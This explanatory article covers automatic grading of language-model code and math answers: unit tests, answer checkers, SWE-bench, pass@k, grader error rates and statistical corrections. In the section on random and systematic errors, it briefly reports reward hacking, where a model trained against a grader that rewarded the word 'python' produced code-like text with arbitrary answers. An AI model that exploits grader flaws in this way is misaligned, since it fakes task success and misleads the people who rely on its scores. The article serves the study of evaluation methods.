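# Automatic grading of code and math outputs from language models: hidden tests, answer checkers and the effect of grading errors on benchmark scores

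## How code and math outputs are graded automatically

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In programming and mathematics, a program usually does the marking because a model may produce thousands of answers, far more than people could read. The program can check code by running it, and many mathematical problems have a single number or expression as the answer, which it can also check. The program that marks an output correct or incorrect is the *grader* (called a "verifier" in many papers). The *harness* is the surrounding software that runs the model, executes the tests and records the verdict. The published score is the share of outputs that the grader accepted, which is usually close to the share that were correct but is not the same quantity.

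Researchers used to grade generated code by its resemblance to a model solution, often with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) explained why this fails in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. A correct program may look nothing like the reference, since many different programs do the same thing, and a wrong program may differ from it by only one character. When they plotted BLEU scores for one model's outputs on four random tasks, the scores of correct and wrong programs overlapped heavily. They instead ran the code, as a few earlier projects had done, and counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, which are small checks that call the code with known inputs. Their benchmark, HumanEval, had 164 hand-written Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. HumanEval is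 now outdated because current models solve nearly all of it and its tests proved too weak, but researchers still grade code by running it against unit tests.

### One program

In one HumanEval task, the model must add up the odd elements at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12. Suppose a programming contest set the same task, and a model replied with a paragraph of explanation and a short C++ program. The program visits positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and adds the element `x` if `x % 2 == 1`, meaning that dividing `x` by two leaves a remainder of one.

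The grader first has to find the program inside the reply. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) uses a set of text patterns to do this. Some replies contain no usable program because the model refused, stopped halfway or wrote in the wrong language. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) records these as compile or runtime errors, so they count as failures.

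Next, the grader compiles the code under fixed settings. The judge in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compiles submissions as C++17 and gives any that fail to build the verdict Compile Error. A program that relied on features from a later version of C++ would fail at this step even if its algorithm were correct.

If the build succeeds, the grader runs the program on the input of each test. It does this in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine, because nobody has vetted the code. A program that uses too much time or memory gets Time Limit Exceeded or Memory Limit Exceeded, and one that crashes gets Runtime Error. Otherwise the grader compares the printed output with the expected output, and a mismatch means Wrong Answer. (Some problems have many valid outputs. One in the set of Hadhoud and colleagues calls for a seating plan, and any valid plan will do. Such problems need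 an *output checker*, a program written for that one problem.)

In the last step, *RefineRL* (2026) counts a program as correct only if it passes every test, and gives no partial credit.

The C++ program above is wrong. In C++ the remainder of −3 divided by 2 is −1, so the program skips negative odd numbers. It gives the right result on all three examples in the HumanEval prompt because none of them contains a negative number. On the list −3, 4, 5, it prints 5 instead of 2. Automatic grading will catch the error only if someone wrote a test of that kind.

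Contest organisers therefore publish a few tests with the problem and keep the others back. *Hidden tests* are tests that decide the verdict and that the model does not see. Some evaluations don't have them. For example, *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* ran each solution on at most three public tests, which the program above could easily pass.

### One mathematical answer

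A mathematics benchmark stores a reference answer for each problem. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the usual checker as a program that extracts part of the model's text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives an example from the company's public ranking of open models. One model ended its solution by stating that the perimeter of a triangle was 14 + 7√2 inches, in simplest radical form. To extract the answer, the checker must pick out the expression and drop the unit and the remark after it. To normalise the answer, the checker translates the typesetting code into an object that computer algebra software can handle, in this case `7*sqrt(2) + 14`, so that the order of the terms and the spacing no longer matter. It then tests whether this object equals the reference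 answer.

The ranking's original checker failed to extract the model's answer because it looked for a set closing phrase beginning "Final answer is", which the model had not used. With nothing to compare, the checker marked the answer wrong. Hugging Face's replacement checker, Math-Verify, extracted the expression.

This type of checker does not grade the reasoning, so a model that makes two mistakes that cancel out gets the same mark as one that solved the problem correctly.

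### Repository tasks

Contest programs are written from scratch, but most professional programming changes existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on such changes. It started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects on the hosting site GitHub, and kept those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. The human-written fix in each pull request became the *reference patch*, also called the gold patch, and the tests became the hidden tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own patch.

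To sort the tests, Jimenez and colleagues ran them once without the reference patch and once with it. Two kinds matter for the verdict:

- Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, labelled FAIL_TO_PASS. These check whether the patch deals with the issue, and Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call them evaluation tests.
- Tests that pass both before and after, labelled PASS_TO_PASS. These are regression tests: they check that the patch has not broken something that used to work.

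Filtering removed candidate tasks that had no FAIL_TO_PASS test. It also removed tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the reference patch, because a programmer who had not seen the patch would be unlikely to guess the function's name. This left 2,294 tasks.

The harness follows the same procedure to grade a model's patch. It restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch, runs the tests and reads the log. The log must show a pass for every test on both lists, and a missing test counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that this grading does not distinguish between a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and no valid patch.

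An average task has 120.8 tests, of which only 9.1 are FAIL_TO_PASS. A few tasks with very many FAIL_TO_PASS tests greatly raise that second average, and 60% of tasks have exactly one. Whether a model is judged to have fixed the reported problem therefore often depends on a single test.

The share of tests passed also does not reliably show whether a task was solved. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, ran a coding agent, a model that works with software tools over many steps, on five tasks from a later subset of SWE-bench. The agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but resolved only one task. Five tasks from one project are far too few to generalize from either figure. In one case, the agent's patch passed 644 of 646 tests and broke nothing, but it did not fix the issue, because the two tests it failed were the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which check for the fix.

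### From verdicts to pass@1 and pass@k

Models usually produce their output with some randomness, so a second attempt at a task may succeed where the first failed. *Pass@1* is the expected share of tasks that a single attempt solves, as judged by the grader. *Pass@k* is the expected share of tasks on which the grader accepts at least one of k attempts.

One could measure pass@k by making exactly k attempts at each task and looking for a success, but the result would jump about from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues make a larger number of attempts, n, count the number c that pass, and compute for each task

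pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction, as *Sequent-Prover* (2026) spells out, is the exact probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong. One minus that is the probability that the draw contains at least one success.

Suppose the grader accepts two of five attempts at a task, and k is 2. There are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts. Three attempts failed, so C(3, 2) = 3 of the pairs contain only failures, and the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Using the success rate of 0.4 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64 instead. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it is biased, giving estimates that are too low on average.

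If fewer than k attempts failed, every draw of k attempts must contain a success, so *Beyond Compression* (2026) sets the estimate to 1. For k = 1, the formula becomes 1 − (n − c)/n = c/n, so pass@1 is the fraction of attempts that succeeded. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, uses three attempts on most tasks, calculates the success rate for each task and averages those rates.

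The number of attempts used to calculate a score varies. Chen and colleagues made 200 per task, and their largest Codex model scored 28.8% at pass@1 and 72.3% at pass@100. In mathematics, *Riemann-Bench* (2026) uses the same estimator with 100 attempts per problem. Hadhoud and colleagues made one attempt at each of 83 contest problems and reported the fraction solved, which is also a pass@1 score but depends much more on chance.

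The n in the formula must be the number of separate attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe an implementation that instead set n to the number of tests run on one submission and c to the number that passed. They compare two submissions that each pass 40% of their tests, with k = 5. The one that passes 4 of 10 tests scores 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252, or 0.976. The one that passes 2 of 5 scores 1.000, because only three tests failed and any draw of five must include a pass.

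Both submissions failed because every test must pass. Each counts as one unsuccessful attempt, so the pass@1 estimate is zero for both, and pass@5 cannot be computed from a single attempt. The misused formula gives the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen tests passes, which does not measure whether the program works. On simulated data with eight attempts per task, Jiang and colleagues got scores between 0.96 and 0.98 when they applied the formula to test counts, and between 0.00 and 0.13 when they applied it to attempts. They call the mistake current practice but demonstrate it only in their own software, CodeBench, so it is unclear how common it is elsewhere.

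### Wrong verdicts and where they come from

Even a properly computed pass@1 counts the attempts that the grader accepted, and a grader can be wrong in two ways.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | right verdict | *false negative*: a share *b* of correct outputs |
| **Output is wrong** | *false positive*: a share *a* of wrong outputs | right verdict |

The C++ program that skips negative numbers is a false positive if no hidden test contains a negative odd number in an even position. The answer for the triangle's perimeter was a false negative under the old checker if 14 + 7√2 was right. The rates *a* and *b* have different denominators because *a* is measured among wrong outputs and *b* among correct ones. The *true score* is the share of outputs that are correct (the top row of the table). The *observed score* is the share that the grader accepts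 (the left-hand column).

Both definitions assume a standard of correctness outside the grader, and someone has to choose that standard. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of graders used in training, gives the example of a right answer reached through faulty steps. Accepting that answer is correct if the benchmark is about final answers, but a false positive if it is about valid reasoning.

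It is easier to prove that a test accepts wrong patches than that it rejects correct ones. Aggarwal and Hu observe that a single wrong patch that passes exposes a weak test, whereas a patch that fails proves nothing by itself because it may be wrong. Someone has to check it against a loosely worded description to decide whether it is correct.

Errors enter at four places. The first is the prompt, which may omit details that the hidden test requires. For example, an issue in SWE-bench from the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a human-screened subset of the benchmark, the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with one exact wording. The project's developers had settled on that wording in a discussion that is not included in the prompt.

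The tests or the reference answer can be wrong even when the prompt is clear. Aggarwal and Hu describe a task from the web framework Django in which a date widget crashes when someone submits a very large year. It is clear from the issue that the crash should stop, but the test passes only if the widget returns the exact string "0-0-0". For other impossible dates, the widget returns what the user typed. A patch that does the same for very large years fixes the crash but fails the test. Tests can also be too lenient.

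Checkers can also make errors when comparing an answer with the reference. A checker that compares strings will reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, and Xin found widely used checkers that accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

The fourth is the environment. OpenAI reports that the SWE-bench software was sometimes so hard to set up reliably that tests failed regardless of the patch. Chen and colleagues found, while collecting training tasks, that some programs kept information between runs, so running them again could give a different outcome. A test that can both pass and fail on the same code is called a *flaky test*. If the grader uses one, the verdict depends partly on when the harness runs it.

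A task is *flawed* if any of these faults makes a correct verdict unlikely. The faults can raise or lower scores, and a benchmark may well contain both kinds.

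## How grading errors change a reported score: the arithmetic

Suppose a model has a true score of *p*, and the grader has a false-positive rate of a and a false-negative rate of b. As shares of all outputs, the grader accepts p(1 − b) that are correct and (1 − p)a that are wrong, which gives

observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Epidemiologists have long used this equation, because screening tests also miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. It also applies to hidden tests and answer checkers, because it depends only on how often the grader errs.

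The table gives the observed score for several true scores, using a grader with a = 0.05 and b = 0.20. These are round numbers for illustration, and measured rates vary widely.

| True score | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 60% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| 90% | 72% | 0.5% | 72.5% |
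| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

Models with true scores of 50% and 60% are 10 points apart, but their reported scores are only 7.5 points apart. Rearranging the equation shows why:

observed score = a + p(1 − a − b) = a + pJ

The factor J = 1 − a − b is called Youden's index, after the statistician who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Here J is 0.75, so the gap between any two models' scores is a quarter smaller than the true gap. J equals 1 only if the grader makes no errors. At J = 0, the grader accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, and every model gets a score of a. If J is negative, better models get lower scores.

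The table also shows that the same grader can raise one model's score and lower another's. The two kinds of error cancel when p = a/(a + b), which is 20% here. The observed score is too high when p is below that point and too low when p is above it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the errors cancel at 75%. False positives therefore matter most for weak models, which give the grader more wrong outputs to accept, and false negatives matter most for strong models.

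### When models change places

If a and b are the same for every model and J is positive, a model with a higher p always gets a higher observed score. Grading errors then shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order.

Grading errors can reverse the order of two models if the error rates differ between them. Suppose one model has a true score of 60% and the grader rejects 25% of its correct answers (b = 0.25), while another has a true score of 55% and the grader rejects 10% of its correct answers (b = 0.10). The grader accepts 5% of wrong answers from both (a = 0.05). The better model's observed score is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 47%. The other's is 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.05, or 51.75%, so the better model trails by 4.75 points instead of leading by 5.

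*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an exact formula for this distortion. Each model's score has a bias of a(1 − p) − bp, and the reported gap is the true gap plus the difference between the biases. In the example, the biases are −13 and −3.25 points, so the reported gap shifts by 9.75 points against the better model. A much smaller difference in b would have been enough to reverse the order. If b is 0.10 for the weaker model, the stronger one loses its lead once its own b exceeds about 0.17.

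*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal in real data. It compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher, but Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind when one language model graded the answers and 11.5 points behind when another did. The graders' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Those values are very low, so the case shows that a reversal can happen in practice but not that it is common.

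Answer format is one reason why b differs between models. In 2024 ChuckMcSneed, a user of Hugging Face's public ranking, asked in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* why that model did so much worse on the mathematics benchmark MATH than others in its family. The ranking's maintainers replied that the model had not used the closing phrase that the old checker required, so even its correct answers did not count. When Hugging Face later switched to the more tolerant Math-Verify, models derived from Qwen took almost all the places just below the leaders in mathematics, and many models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking. The earlier rejections of correct answers were false negatives if the benchmark is meant to test only mathematics, not format.

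In repository tasks, a model may have memorized the reference patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the reference patch, or details of the problem statement, word for word on some tasks. This matters most where the hidden test requires something that isn't in the prompt. In the Django task with the date widget, for example, only a model that has memorized the patch is likely to return "0-0-0". Memorization therefore distorts a comparison both by lowering b and by raising p, since a recited patch is correct.

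The false-positive rate may also vary between models. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports what happened when programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks, were run on much larger test suites. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed. Part of this pattern would appear even if the false-positive rate a were the same for every model, because a weak model produces more wrong programs. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, 20% of the accepted outputs are wrong for a model with a true score of 20%, but only 1.5% for a model with a true score of 80%. The finding shows that a pass is weaker evidence of a correct program when it comes from a weak model, but it does not by itself show that the tests accept a larger share of that model's wrong programs.

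### Tasks that no answer can pass

A false-negative rate of 0.20 is an average. The grader might reject one in five correct outputs on every task, or it might reject every output on a fifth of the tasks, because their tests or reference answers are wrong, and accept every correct output on the rest.

Suppose a grader rejects 20% of correct solutions. A model that solves every task then scores 80% at pass@1, whether the rejections are random or all fall on the same fifth of the tasks. If each correct solution independently has a 20% chance of being rejected, the model's pass@2 is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. If a fifth of the tasks are unpassable, its score stays at 80% however many attempts it gets. In general, the maximum score is 1 − u, where u is the share of unpassable tasks. Any difference between models on those tasks also disappears, since they all score zero there.

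The ceiling that unpassable tasks put on a score is easy to overlook while scores are low. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the tasks were unpassable. At the lower score, those tasks would make up 13% of a model's failures. At the higher score, they would make up about half, so about half of the failures would be no evidence of what the model cannot do.

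Repairing such tasks can raise scores a great deal. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which revised flawed questions in the exam benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, found that the six models it lists scored 30 to 40 points higher on those questions after revision.

The ceiling can differ between models. If a test requires a string that the task doesn't state, a model can in practice pass only if it has memorised the patch. A score above the estimated ceiling may therefore indicate memorised answers, or that the estimate of u was too high.

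### Repeated attempts

False positives that barely change pass@1 can account for most of pass@k. Suppose a model never solves a task, so its true pass@k is zero for every k, and the grader accepts each wrong attempt with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that the grader rejects ten attempts in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so measured pass@10 is about 40%. Measured pass@100 is over 99%.

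More generally, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) writes the chance that the grader accepts one attempt at a task as

s = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

where p is now the model's chance of solving that particular task. If the attempts are independent, pass@k for the task is 1 − (1 − s)^k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the same form with k as high as 256. At that point, a false-positive rate of just 1% would give a pass@k of 92% on a task that the model never solves.

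Random false negatives lower pass@k, but this effect fades as k grows, because a model that can solve a task will eventually produce a correct output that the grader accepts. With many attempts, the remaining error comes from false positives. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, and the grader has a false-positive rate of a = 0.05 and a false-negative rate of b = 0.20, the true pass@10 is 65% and the observed value is 74%. At pass@1, the same error rates raise the result only from 10% to 12.5%.

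False positives also limit what a user can gain by trying again until the tests pass. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, had already warned of errors in software tests. In the example, the grader accepts 12.5% of attempts, and 8% of all attempts are both accepted and correct. The first program to pass is therefore correct only 64% of the time, and allowing more attempts does not change that. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a weak model often cannot match a single attempt by a strong one, however many attempts it makes. In their simulation on HumanEval, which rewarded correct programs and penalized false positives, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computation. This is because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be false.

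### Random and systematic errors

The figure of 40% depends on the errors being independent, and often they are not. The C++ program that skips negative odd numbers, for example, gets the same verdict every time. Suppose a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, and 5% of the tasks have tests that miss it. Then pass@1 and pass@10 are both 5%, because every attempt at a task gets the same verdict.

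Real benchmarks probably fall somewhere between the two. If the false-positive rate is 10% on half the tasks and zero on the others, the average is still 5%, but pass@10 for a model that solves nothing is 33%. For a given average, pass@k is highest when the rate is the same on every task. So a single published value of a is enough to calculate the effect on pass@1, but not on pass@k.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grading error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and *systematic* if it depends on the task or on something in the output, such as a particular keyword or closeness to the right number. Grading the same output again does not necessarily make a systematic error random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated verdicts on one output are not independent, so a majority vote among them may repeat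 the mistake.

The distinction matters even more when graders supply the rewards in training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled a common training method with random grading errors and found that J scales the learning signal. The model improves when J is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect grader, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Their experiments on Python tasks showed the same boundary at zero. Egashira and colleagues then tested systematic errors on arithmetic problems. When the grader accepted any output containing the word "python", one model started writing code-like text with arbitrary answers, and its true performance fell to almost nothing. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less harm, because the model could add the word and still solve the problem. Systematic errors do not always have such an effect. *When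 the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models against a weak test suite with naturally occurring false positives and found that the share of false positives did not grow. Gupta and Joshi, surveying 58 studies, likewise conclude that the damage depends less on how often the grader errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

### Why more tasks do not remove the bias

A score also has sampling error, because another set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different result. This error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With an observed score of 50%, the usual 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points for 100 tasks and ±1 point for 10,000.

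Adding tasks to a benchmark narrows the interval around the observed score but does not reduce the bias from grading errors. If a = 0.05, b = 0.20 and the true score is 60%, the expected observed score is 50% however many tasks there are. With 100 tasks, the interval is roughly 40% to 60%, which just reaches the true score. With 10,000 tasks, it narrows to 49% to 51% and excludes the true score.

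Some analyses treat flawed tasks as extra noise instead. *SALUS* (2026) does this for BIRD, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries. It estimates that 37% of the questions in the development set are flawed, and assumes that each could shift the gap between two systems by the most a single question can, in either direction and independently of the others. On that assumption, the flaws could account for any gap below about 5 points, and the benchmark cannot distinguish the top system from the next 20.

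*SALUS* calls this a worst case, which is true only if the flaws are independent. Independent flaws partly cancel, so the threshold would fall if BIRD added more questions with the same share of errors. Flaws that consistently favour one system would add up. *SALUS* contains some evidence of a shared pattern. Rankings on the development set and the hidden test set had a correlation of 0.66, but the correlation predicted from the estimated error rate was only 0.41 if the test set was clean. The same annotation habits probably affected both sets and gave some systems an advantage on each.

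### Removing only one kind of flawed task

Dropping flawed tasks from a benchmark can make a score less accurate if the search for them finds only one kind of flaw.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, each with its own grader, ten graders reject every output, eight accept every output, and the other 82 grade correctly. A model solves 45 of the 82 tasks that are graded correctly.

| Tasks kept | Accepted | Score |
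|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 45 + 8 = 53 | 53.0% |
| Without the 10 that reject everything | 53 of 90 | 58.9% |
| Without the 8 that accept anything | 45 of 92 | 48.9% |
| Only the 82 sound tasks | 45 of 82 | 54.9% |

The raw score was 1.9 points below the score on the sound tasks, because the two kinds of flaw largely offset each other. Dropping only the tasks that reject everything leaves the lenient tasks in place and makes the score 4 points too high, while dropping only the lenient tasks makes it 6 points too low. Removing only one kind of flawed task can thus make the score less accurate than removing none, even if the reviewers judged every task they removed correctly.

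Audits easily become one-sided because people tend to investigate failures. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. This sample is useful for finding tests that reject correct patches, but it is unlikely to include tests that accept almost any patch, because models usually pass them.

An example from economics shows the reverse problem, in which only the positives are checked. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) discusses an earlier study that used a classifier to mark job postings as remote work. To check the classifier, the researchers drew 1,000 postings and read the 26 it had flagged, nine of which were not remote. That gives a false-positive rate, but any remote jobs the classifier missed were among the 974 postings they did not read. In another data set, from LinkedIn, removing the false positives did not reduce the bias,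 because all of it came from the misses. A benchmark audit needs to sample both passes and failures for the same reason.

The 54.9% is the model's score on the sound tasks. It matches the true score on all 100 tasks only if the flawed tasks were about as hard as the others, and tasks with vague prompts may well be harder.

### Correcting the score instead

Anyone who knows a and b can also solve the equation for p:

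p = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − b)

This is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, and *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced it for medical tests. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, it changes an observed score of 50% to 0.45/0.75, or 60%. For the benchmark of 100 tasks, if the flawed tasks are as hard as the rest, a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, and the corrected score is 0.45/0.82, or 54.9%, the same as before.

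People estimate a and b by labelling a sample of outputs by hand and comparing the labels with the grader's verdicts. The correction assumes that the labels are right, that J is above zero, and that the grader has the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the outputs being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the method still works when the labelled sample and the benchmark contain different shares of correct outputs, provided the grader's errors depend only on whether an output is correct.

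If the error rates are wrong, the corrected score can fall below 0% or above 100%. The grader in the example should give scores between 5% and 80%, and the correction would turn an observed score of 83% into 104%. The Bristol Vaccine Centre, whose statistical software includes the correction, warns of this problem and says that exact error rates are very hard to obtain.

Small errors in the estimated rates matter much more when J is small, because the formula divides by J. In the example, estimating b as 0.15 instead of 0.20 moves the corrected score from 60% to 56%. With a poor grader that has a = 0.30 and b = 0.50, J is only 0.20, and a true score of 60% gives an observed score of 42%. Estimating a as 0.35 instead of 0.30 then lowers the corrected score to 47%, so a 5-point mistake in one rate causes a 13-point error in the score.

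The uncertainty from a thin labelled sample grows in the same way. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score. With o for the observed score, n for the number of scored outputs, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the labelled sample, it is

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + p²b(1 − b)/m₁] / J²

Only the first term shrinks when the benchmark grows. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the observed score is 50%, and the labelled sample contains 50 wrong and 50 correct outputs. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, the corrected score is 60%, plus or minus 11 points. With an unlimited number of tasks, the margin would still be 9 points. Keeping the benchmark at 500 tasks but labelling 500 outputs of each kind would cut the margin to under 7 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first and using the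 results to decide which kind needs more labels.

Other methods use the labels more efficiently. *Prediction-powered inference* measures how far the grader's average verdict is from the true average in the labelled sample and subtracts that difference from the observed score. If the grader accepts 52 of 100 labelled outputs and 60 are correct, the method adds 8 points to the observed score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered estimates vary less than Rogan-Gladen estimates in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates p, a and b together and confines the error rates to a plausible range. This prevents a handful of labels from producing extreme values, but the estimates are somewhat biased if the range is wrong.

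Comparisons between models are harder to correct, because each model may need its own error rates. Labelling one sample and using it for every model takes less work, but in Fiedler's biology case it moved the estimates further from the true gap of +4.8 points. The raw gaps were −12.7 and −11.5 points, and the shared correction changed them to −33.0 and −21.8. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave intervals roughly 100 points wide. A refined form of prediction-powered inference got the sign right but estimated the gap at about 14 points. None of the methods gave a satisfactory answer, because J was so close to zero.

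The correction can be inconclusive even with a much better grader, as Crayton found in a case from October 2026. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. The arithmetic is the same for comparing prompts as for comparing models. An automatic scorer looked for the claims and agreed with a reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample. The reference rater was also a language model, so its labels can also be wrong.

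The scorer flagged unsupported claims 11.3 points more often when the follow-up prompt insisted that the thing existed than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. But the scorer's false-positive rate was about 18% after the insistent prompt and 4% after the neutral one. Correcting each prompt's rate separately cut the gap to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the corrected result is compatible with a large increase, no effect or a large decrease. The interval is this wide mainly because the error rates came from only 48 labelled responses per prompt. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two false-positive rates would take about 292 responses per prompt that contain no unsupported claim.

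The reference rater had also labelled all 300 pairs of responses in the comparison. Its labels gave a gap of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Crayton recommends labelling the same cases on both sides of a comparison in this way, and using the correction only when that would cost too much.

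## Contest judges tried on programs known to be right or wrong

Measuring a and b requires outputs already known to be right or wrong, and programming contests provide many of them. CodeContests, a dataset DeepMind released in 2022 with its contest-programming system AlphaCode, holds millions of programs by human competitors along with the contest sites' verdicts. The official tests are harder to obtain. Codeforces, one of the main contest sites, does not show its longer tests in full, and *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad and university contest problems, notes that the site also forbids automated access to its judge. Benchmark builders therefore write their own tests, and researchers can compare the results with the old verdicts to see how often the new tests are wrong.

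### How a contest judge reaches a verdict

The judge first compiles the program, and the compiler settings can change the outcome. For this reason, Shi, Yin and colleagues copied the Windows compilers of Codeforces in *CodeHacker* (2026). One of the site's settings reserves 256 megabytes for the call stack, the memory that tracks nested function calls. A program that recurses very deeply may need most of that and would crash with the 8 megabytes that Linux typically allows. The integer type `long` has 32 bits on Windows and usually 64 on Linux, so a large sum can overflow on Windows but not on Linux.

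The judge then runs the program on each test and measures its time and memory. The time and memory limits are part of the task because they separate efficient algorithms from slow ones. With 200,000 numbers, a program that compares every number with every other needs 40 billion steps, while one that sorts them needs a few million. Both programs finish instantly on ten numbers, so the slow one gets the verdict Time Limit Exceeded only on a large test.

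A single test can contain many small cases, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how thoroughly a judge examines a program. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that 439 of its 500 problems have several cases in each input file.

If the program finishes in time, the judge compares its output with the stored one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, a rebuilt version of CodeContests, list several standard ways of doing this:

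| Comparison | What must match | Stored output | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Every character, including spaces | `3 5` | `3 5` | `3 5` with an extra space |
| Tokens | The words or numbers, whatever the spacing | `1.5` | `1.5` with an extra space | `1.50` |
| Numeric tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | The value, within an absolute or relative error of 10⁻⁶ | `1.5` | `1.5000004` | `1.51` |
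| Yes or no | The word, in upper or lower case | `YES` | `yes` | `no` |

The wrong comparison method can cause a judge to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Token comparison rejects `1.50` when the stored answer is `1.5`, even though the numbers are equal. An absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can be too loose, because it accepts a program that prints 0 when the correct answer is 0.0000004.

### Problems with several valid answers

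Suppose a problem asks for any shortest path from town 1 to town 4. Roads of length 1 connect town 1 to towns 2 and 3, and connect each of those to town 4. The paths `1 2 4` and `1 3 4` are equally short, so both are correct. If the problem setter's program printed `1 2 4` and that was stored as the expected output, a plain comparison marks a correct program wrong when it tries town 3 first and prints `1 3 4`.

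An output checker avoids this. It reads the input, the program's output and the stored output, and then works through the answer:

1. It confirms that the printed path starts at town 1 and ends at town 4.
2. It confirms that a road joins each town on the path to the next.
3. It adds up the road lengths and compares the total with the length of the stored path.

If the path's total length equals that of the stored answer, the answer is correct, and if it is longer, the answer is wrong. If it is shorter, the stored answer was not a shortest path, and someone has to repair the test.

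Storing every valid output would not work, because a map of 20 such diamonds in a row would have 2²⁰, or about a million, shortest paths. Plain comparison also errs systematically. A correct program always passes if it breaks ties the way the setter's program does, but otherwise it fails whenever its tie-breaking leads to a different output from the setter's.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid answers, yet CodeContests came without output checkers. *Large Language Monkeys* ran the dataset's own correct Python solutions against its tests, and some of those solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems. The causes included missing checkers and invalid inputs.

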